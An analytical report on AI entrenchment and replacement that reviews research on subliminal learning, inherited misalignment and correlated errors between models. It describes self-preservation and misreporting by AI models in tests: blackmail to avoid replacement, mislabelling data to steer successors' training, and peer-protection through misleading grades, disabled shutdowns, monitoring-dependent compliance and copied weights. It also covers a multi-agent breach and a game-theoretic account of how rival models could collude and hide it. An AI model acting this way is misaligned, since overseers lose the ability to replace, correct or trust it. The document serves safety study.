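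The old model may also help to train its successor. It might write example answers for the successor to imitate, or score the successor's answers so that training reinforces the high-scoring ones. A grader that gives higher scores to answers like its own, as some models do, would push the successor towards its own habits. A misaligned grader could do this on purpose, but it could also happen unintentionally.

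Developers can filter out anything that looks bad in the old model's writing before training a replacement on it, but research on "subliminal learning" suggests that the replacement can still pick up the old model's faults.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment in five steps:

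1. They gave one model, the teacher, standing instructions telling it that it loved a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. They trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instructions about cats.
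5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The student often acquired the teacher's preference. Before training with a teacher that preferred wolves, a small Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent with its default system prompt, and in up to 97.9 per cent when the system prompt in both training and testing identified it as ChatGPT.

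*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how lists of numbers could teach a love of cats. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes everything it produces, including the numbers. A student with the same weights can learn to match those numbers by making a similar internal shift, which also makes it favour cats. When Blank and colleagues blocked that direction in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. A different model represents ideas differently, so the same numbers should do little to make it favour cats.

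Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student needed to share a base model, the model both started from. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested that condition with small research models that exist in many variants. It compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of runs in which a student favoured the animal more than any control did, and the median gain in those runs.

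| What the teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo models) | 14% | 2.5 |

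A hidden trait can pass between models that don't share a base model, but the effect is usually much weaker. A few student models gained far more than the median, up to 61 points in the runs where the models shared neither property. The results suggest that a developer who continues from the old weights is more likely to pass on a hidden trait than one who starts afresh, even if both use the same data. Customers often can't tell which the developer has done.

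The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect vanished. It also mostly vanished when they changed the student's standing instructions between training and testing, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. A preference that mostly disappears when the instructions change would be an unreliable way to pass on a long-term plan.

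But Tang and colleagues did transmit a preference when they trained all the weights of a small model, so the dispute over LoRA remains open. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers are still debating whether the experiments involve the same mechanism.

### Inherited misalignment

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether harmful behaviour passes from one model to another, as a harmless liking for wolves can. They trained a model to give bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model on harmless prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but an AI grader gave it a very low rating for safety, truthfulness and helpfulness.

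With Llama 3.1, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time and the teachers 83.3 per cent. The students' results depended on how they learned and on the prompts.

| How the student learned | Misaligned answers, general prompts | Misaligned answers, mathematics prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | 71.5% | 31.8% |
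| Writing its own answers while the teacher scored each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |

For the first two methods, Askin and colleagues had removed any answers to the general prompts that showed misalignment. In the third, the student saw none of the teacher's writing and became misaligned from the teacher's scores alone. This is the closest evidence here for the risk of letting an old model grade its successor. In a separate test, an AI filter removed 15 to 20 per cent of the student's own answers before they could affect training, but the student still became about as misaligned as it did without the filter.

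This happened in Llama 3.1, even though Nief and colleagues found no effect in that model with animals and lists of numbers. Ordinary prose may carry more of the teacher's behaviour than numbers do, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

The figures are limited evidence because the teacher and student began as the same model, the models were small, and the training again used LoRA. The fault was also easy to see, since a few medical questions would have revealed the student's bad advice. A model that behaved well until it had an opportunity to entrench itself would be harder to catch. *Beyond Owls* (2026) comes a little closer to that case by reporting that backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, can be transmitted through unrelated text. In another of its experiments, the text carried the skill of counting letters in words from one copy of Qwen3.6-35B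 to another.

### Rivals that learned from one another

A rival's model has different weights, and different people trained it. But its developer may have trained it on answers from the model it replaces, a practice called distillation.

Some models are publicly known to have been trained on the outputs of others. Academic researchers built Vicuna, a chatbot released in 2023, by training Meta's Llama on people's conversations with ChatGPT. DeepSeek published versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on the outputs of its own model, R1. A firm that switched from R1 to one of these versions would have had a model that carried Meta's or Alibaba's name but had learned its reasoning from R1.

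Other links may never become public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. One model could have been a copy of the other or trained on its outputs, or the leaderboard could have contained an error. A customer could not have learned of the resemblance from the companies' names, but could have found it by comparing the models' wrong answers.

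Distillation passes on traits that are visible in a model's answers, such as its style, common mistakes and the kinds of request it refuses. Hidden traits seem less likely to pass to another company's model. Preferences can pass between model families through ordinary prose, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* notes that such text contains subtle traces of the preference, which people and AI graders can often find.

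Tang and colleagues did get stronger transfer between different models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 such pairs. But in one pair they examined further, almost nothing passed once they excluded animal names from the student's training, so most of the signal had come from those words. A developer also has full access to its own model's probabilities, while a competitor that buys access through an API may receive only text.

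### How often rivals make the same mistakes

Models can resemble each other without having learned from each other. Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) puts the agreement on its legal questions at 87 per cent.

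Part of the overlap in models' errors comes from the questions, because exam writers include wrong answers that look right, and people choose them too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

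More capable models also seem to share more of their mistakes. To show this fairly, a measure has to allow for accuracy, because two models that are nearly always right will agree on most questions anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure that does so:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

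Two models agree, in this sense, when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90 per cent accurate would agree on 82 per cent of questions, because both would be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. If they agree on 91 per cent instead, the score is the 9 points of extra agreement divided by the 18 points possible, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own version also accounts for whether the models chose the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

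Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. Leaving out pairs from the same developer removes most cases where one model inherited its mistakes from another, but not cases where a model learned from a competitor's outputs. The tests were also multiple-choice, and the researchers do not claim to have found the cause.

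Kim and colleagues' data suggest that, on their first leaderboard, how often two models agreed on their errors depended much more on their accuracy than on whether the same company made them. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. On the second leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared architecture added 7.6, and accuracy added about 5.

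The most recent measurements cover models that firms might swap in 2026. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to decide which of two answers was better in 400 cases. They were right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

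Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that errors on a mixture of standard tests had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect among 15 small models that were estimating quantities. For mistakes of this kind, switching to a different company's model gives a customer little more independence than switching to another model from the same company.

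Hossain and colleagues found that small open-weight models were more independent, with errors that had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier models. But most of these small models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the result is little evidence about large open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. They were also right only 66 per cent of the time, so an insurer might use one to check a few of its decisions but could hardly give it all the claims.

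### When shared mistakes go unnoticed

A firm that asks several models for a second opinion may overestimate how much evidence their agreement provides. Hossain and colleagues treat *n* judges with correlation *ρ* as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, so three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

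Choosing a grader from an unrelated family only partly solves this. A grader that makes a certain mistake will mark it as correct in other answers, whichever model made it. Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy.

When different models make the same mistakes, the people they assess can suffer even if every firm is free to switch models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20 per cent got none, perhaps partly because some firms picked the same model. Similarly, if one insurer's model rejects a customer's valid claim,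 the customer might fare no better with a competitor that uses another model.

A firm with several backups can also underestimate its risk if it relies on figures for pairs of models. Suppose three models each have a 10 per cent chance of being unfit, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The chance that all three are unfit could be anywhere from 1 to 5.5 per cent. At 1 per cent, faults nearly always affect exactly two of the three, leaving one good model, while at 5.5 per cent the third model is unfit whenever the other two are.

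Chen's measurements are closer to the worse case, in which models share faults. All 67 models in his sample failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail only 2.3 per cent. Seventeen problems is a small number, though, and a few could reflect errors in the answer key, which would make every model appear wrong.

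### Evidence that faults need not carry over

Some models from different companies behave very differently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the error patterns of one group of models matched closely over 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. With so few tasks, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.36, which would still be low. Claude and Gemini were also the two best performers, which does not fit the idea that better models always become more alike. How similar two models look evidently depends a good deal on the task.

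Successive versions from one developer can also differ. For example, the warmth that led people to defend GPT-4o did not fully carry over to GPT-5. But a less visible fault may persist even when a model's manner changes.

The best evidence that training can remove a fault comes from Askin and colleagues. They made models misaligned, then retrained them with an aligned teacher on general prompts not specifically about safety. In the OLMo models, all three ways of learning brought misaligned answers back close to their original level. Aligned teachers had a stronger effect than misaligned ones, whose students never became quite as bad as their teachers. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain the difference.

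A developer that has discovered a fault has a good chance of producing a successor without it. The experiments that support this made the task easier in one respect, because the researchers had created the fault themselves and knew how to test for it. A developer whose tests cannot detect a fault also cannot confirm that retraining has removed it.

### Shared mistakes and shared goals

Hossain and colleagues' 0.56 should not be put into the formula at the start of this section, because it measures a different correlation. It compares three particular models over hundreds of questions, whereas the formula requires how often one developer's model is unfit when another's is. Two accountants who took the same course may make the same errors on a tax return, but that would be weak evidence about whether both would steal from a client. Estimating the correlation the formula requires would take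 a large sample of models from separate developers, including some with serious hidden faults, and no such sample exists.

Models could still share goals even if none had learned from another. If Christiano is right that training can favour influence-seeking policies because they perform well, the same could happen at every company that trains models in a similar way. Several models could then be unfit for the same reason.

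Two models of this kind would have similar goals, but not necessarily a shared one. Each might want influence for itself, just as two candidates for the same job both want to be hired. An operator who replaced one with the other would be no safer, but the first model would still have lost its position to a competitor. It would gain from being replaced only if the new model pursued an outcome that the old one also wanted, and similar mistakes are not evidence of that.

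To separate these possibilities, researchers could give a model a goal that takes many steps to achieve, train successors from it by each of the routes above, and see whether any successor pursues the same goal when the instructions and tasks change. The traits passed on in the published experiments described here were mostly preferences for animals, bad advice or a simple skill. Researchers could also give rival models from several developers the same long tasks, with opportunities to make themselves harder to remove, and check whether the ones that misbehave help each other or only themselves.

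## What an AI system would be trying to preserve

An AI system's aims determine which replacements it would have reason to prevent, but the entrenchment claim doesn't specify those aims. If the insurer replaces model A with a model that pursues the same hidden goal, the change may not set back that goal at all. If A's only goal were to stay in service, any replacement would defeat it.

A system could be trying to preserve its own continued running, its weights, its goals (whichever system carries them) or other models.

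| What it wants to preserve | If the next version in the family takes over | If a rival's model takes over | Whose entrenchment would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own continued running | The aim fails | The aim fails | Its own |
| Its weights | No harm if the provider stores them | No harm if the provider stores them | The provider's |
| Its goals, in any system | The aim fails only if the new version lacks the goals | The aim probably fails, unless the rival has the same goals | That of any family or group that shares the goals |
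| Other models | They survive, but lose a protector | They survive, but lose a protector | That of frontier models as a group |

An AI system that wanted to keep running might be trying to preserve a single instance or every copy of its version. An instance usually stops when its task ends, so a system that cared only about its own instance would have hours or days to make itself indispensable. A system that regarded every copy of its version as itself would have until the provider retired that version. In either case, being replaced by the same developer's next version would be as bad for the system as being replaced by a rival's model.

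Being replaced barely affects a system that wants to preserve its weights. The insurer can stop using A without anyone deleting A's weights, and the provider may keep them, as Anthropic has promised to do for its public models. Such a system would gain little from being indispensable to the insurer.

A system that cares about its goals could gain much more from the entrenchment of its model family than one that cares only about continuing to run. Suppose the provider is certain to replace A within a year, and the insurer has a 70 per cent chance of staying with the family for that year. A could raise this to 90 per cent by making the provider's products harder to leave. If the next version has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting A's goal, the chance that the insurer ends the year using a model with that goal rises from 35 to 45 per cent. If the chance of inheritance is 5 per cent, the increase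 is only from 3.5 to 4.5 per cent. A system that cares only about continuing to run gains nothing, because it will be replaced anyway.

### Experiments that change the replacement

Researchers can look for these aims by varying what they tell a model about its replacement. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports the company's own tests of the model. In one set, fictional emails again gave the model material to blackmail someone, this time an engineer who was about to replace it with a new AI system. Even when the emails stated that the replacement shared the model's values and was more capable, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values, but by at most 16 percentage points, since it could not exceed 100 per cent.

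Taken literally, the result suggests that the model cared about both its goals and continuing to run, and that running mattered more. If it had cared only about its goals, a successor with the same values should have removed most of its reason to object, whereas the successor's values should have made no difference if it had cared only about running.

An artificial test is weak evidence for that conclusion. Claude Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, and it had been instructed to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. It may also have doubted the emails' claims about its successor. Anthropic's larger study that year found similar behaviour in models from several developers, but the company acknowledged that it had forced the models into "binary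 choices between failure and harm" (Fortune, 2025).

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests by that summer. Newer experiments have looked for subtler signs of self-preservation. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a slightly better system should replace a deployed one. Each model considered the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate replacement.

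Thirteen of the 23 models favoured themselves both as the deployed system and as the candidate in more than 40 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 did so in 61.3 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 3.5 per cent. The 13 models cited switching costs when they were the deployed system and dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate. The candidate was better by about 2 percentage points on average, so either recommendation was often defensible, but an impartial adviser would give the same one in both roles.

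The bias fell when Migliarini and colleagues described the successor as a continuation of the model, and rose when they described the two as competitors. We would expect this from a system that cares about something a successor can carry forward. However, the same model argued for keeping the deployed system or for replacing it depending on the role the prompt gave it, so the models may only have been playing an advocate. Longer reasoning also reduced the bias in the models where the researchers tested it, which is further evidence against a firm underlying aim.

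Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, came closest to testing the aims separately. They trained copies of five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the model means by "I". The answer was the model's running process, weights, model family, goal or preferences, depending on the copy. The dialogues contained no wishes or intentions.

Hao and Ho then asked each copy whether it would approve a change that ended the thing it identified with. In another test, a maintainer proposed to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to a replacement that could do the job equally well. The replacement was either identical to the model or unrelated to it.

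| What the model identified with | Rise in rejections of a change that would end it (percentage points) | Approved an identical replacement | Approved an unrelated replacement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing in particular (original models) | – | 47% | 58% |
| Running process | 52 | 11% | 5% |
| Weights | 45 | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 27 | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 8 | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 24 | 84% | 13% |

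Models that identified with their running process rejected nearly every replacement, since any replacement would end that process. The other trained models usually accepted an identical replacement but were much less willing to accept an unrelated one. Replacement by an unrelated model is the closest this test comes to a customer switching to a rival's model, but it is harsher, because changing providers does not delete anyone's weights.

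The original models showed no such attachment. They were slightly more willing to accept replacement by an unrelated system than by an identical one, and they described an identical copy as themselves less than 1 per cent of the time.

Hao and Ho also let the models decide how to set up a more capable successor. In 96 per cent of their answers, the original models chose a successor that would follow the human operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so less than half the time, and chose to train the successor as their own continuation in 43 to 48 per cent of answers. Models that identified with their weights or running process, which could not carry over to a successor, made that choice in about 10 per cent of answers.

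These were multiple-choice answers from models the researchers had trained to hold a particular view of themselves, so they are weak evidence about what a commercial model would do. They do show that what a model is trying to preserve matters. If a successor can preserve the same thing, the model may try to shape the successor instead of resisting replacement.

Lynch and colleagues found signs of this in commercial models. They gave models records of conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because following it would have helped with mass surveillance. The models had to label each record by whether Claude had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

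When the prompt said that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 16.7 per cent when the prompt said that developers would train against the opposite label. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave the wrong label only 1.1 to 14.4 per cent of the time when the correct one would count against refusals. But Lynch and colleagues chose conversations about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison between companies is not fair.

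Clearer instructions reduced the rate for Mythos Preview to 6.7 per cent, although it then often declined to give a label. Many people would share its view of mass surveillance, but a model with worse values could influence its successors in the same way. Such a model would not have to be indispensable to any customer. If its developer used its labels in training, it could pass on its values even if customers later replaced it.

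### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would protect other AI systems. The researchers gave eight models office tasks that, if done properly, would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent, the peer. In some scenarios the model graded the peer's work, and in others it managed files on a server that held the peer's weights. Nobody asked the model to protect the peer. The model had information only about how the two had worked together, and the researchers varied whether the peer had been a trusted, middling or uncooperative colleague.

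All eight models protected the peer at least some of the time, in one or more of these ways:

- they gave misleading assessments;
- they interfered with the shutdown process;
- they followed instructions only when they expected monitoring;
- they moved the peer's weights to another server.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown process for a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro moved a trusted peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. These are the highest figures for each model, not averages. Gizmodo reports that GLM 4.7 relied mostly on misleading assessments. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. The models also protected uncooperative peers, but less strongly.

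Models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown process in 31 per cent of trials with a peer and 1 per cent without one. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports the same pattern in a separate experiment on four models. Mentioning a peer raised self-preservation from 1 to 43 per cent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its shutdown would deprive the peer of a partner. A model that resists shutdown might therefore be acting for another system's sake rather than its own, and a researcher could not tell which from the resistance alone.

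*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes two broad explanations that the researchers considered. The models might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or something like "AI solidarity". Solidarity would be a bigger problem for the substitutability objection, because rival models might then protect each other from the people trying to replace them.

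A later replication on five of the models tested this by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave an honest low score. Across the four models in this part of the study, protection of humans did not differ significantly from protection of AI peers. This is fairly good evidence against a loyalty specific to AI, at least in the grading scenarios. A model that simply dislikes harming colleagues might even object when the insurer dismisses the claims handlers who serve as its fallback.

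The replication also confirmed that models protected trusted peers more than uncooperative ones in most scenarios, but it could not confirm the size of the effect. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues reran their own unchanged experiment on Gemini 3 Flash and also got different results, possibly because Google had since updated the model's service. The 99.7 per cent figure may therefore no longer describe the model customers use.

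More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to protect its peer, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less likely to. A stable aim should not depend so heavily on a setting that users can change, though longer reasoning could give a model more opportunity to notice a conflict and act on it.

The experiments took place in a fictional company, and models may behave differently when nothing depends on their choices. Kahn mentions Google DeepMind research that found earlier cases of scheming for self-preservation almost vanished once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told him that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran some tests in harnesses that companies use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently moved a peer's weights.

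Whatever the cause, this behaviour could interfere with a swap. If the insurer asks model B to assess A's work, and B knows that a bad result will end A's service, B may rate A's work too generously. The insurer can reduce the problem by not telling B what depends on the assessment.

### Coordination among copies

Models would need to coordinate to entrench themselves as a group, not just protect one another in separate tests. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation did coordinate in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

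The incident is strong evidence that instances can organise themselves without being told to, but much weaker evidence that they would organise to survive. METR concluded that the agents' main goal was to understand how the evaluation scored them, a goal that came from their task. About 500 agents did not join the attack, so coordination was far from complete even among agents in the same evaluation.

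All the agents also came from one developer. They had similar training, similar tasks and a way to communicate, all of which Drexler thinks make collusion easier. Claude, Gemini and GPT agents working for different customers would have less in common and fewer opportunities to find one another. Replacing one company's agents with another's would break up a group like the one in July, unless the new agents had a reason to join it.

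### Why rivals would struggle to cooperate

Rival models would face a free-rider problem, because a model that secretly encourages dependence on all of them shares the benefit with the others but bears the risk of discovery alone. Suppose models A and B can each attempt this. Each attempt brings both models a benefit of 3, in whatever units they value survival, and brings the model that attempts it a loss of 5.

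| | B takes the risk | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the risk | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 2, B gains 3 |
| A does nothing | A gains 3, B loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

A and B would both do better if both took the risk than if neither did. But each does better by doing nothing, whatever the other does, so if each cares only about itself, neither acts.

B could do even better by making itself easy to remove. It could keep records that any model can read, help the insurer's staff stay in practice and expose A's attempts at entrenchment. An insurer worried about dependence would then have reason to give B the work. This competitive pressure works only if customers can recognise such a model and are willing to choose it. A firm that is cutting costs may instead drop the system that is easiest to remove, as Hendrycks fears.

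A shared goal would remove the free-rider problem. If A and B want the same outcome and are equally useful in bringing it about, A counts B's gain of 3 as well as its own. Taking the risk is then worth 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 to A, even if B does nothing. Similar goals, such as each wanting power for itself, would not be enough.

Models that reason alike might cooperate without a shared goal. Two copies of one model in the same position will probably make the same choice, so each can largely ignore the outcomes in which only one acts. In the remaining outcomes, acting gains 1 and not acting gains nothing, which favours acting. This argument is much weaker for models from different companies, because neither can assume that the other will make the same choice.

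Repeated dealings could also support cooperation. Suppose A and B face the same choice every month, and each stops cooperating for good once the other fails to take its turn at the risk. Continuing to cooperate is worth 1 a month, while letting the other take the risk alone is worth 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is the better choice only if the dealings will last at least three months on average. If the defector also gains work worth 2 because it is easy to remove, the dealings must last at least five months on average. A model version that is replaced after two months would not be around long enough, but an arrangement that successive versions inherited could last for years.

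Each model would also have to know whether the other had done its part, which is difficult when both must hide their actions from their developers and customers. They could report to each other through a private channel, but people might discover it, and either model could win its rival's customers by revealing it.
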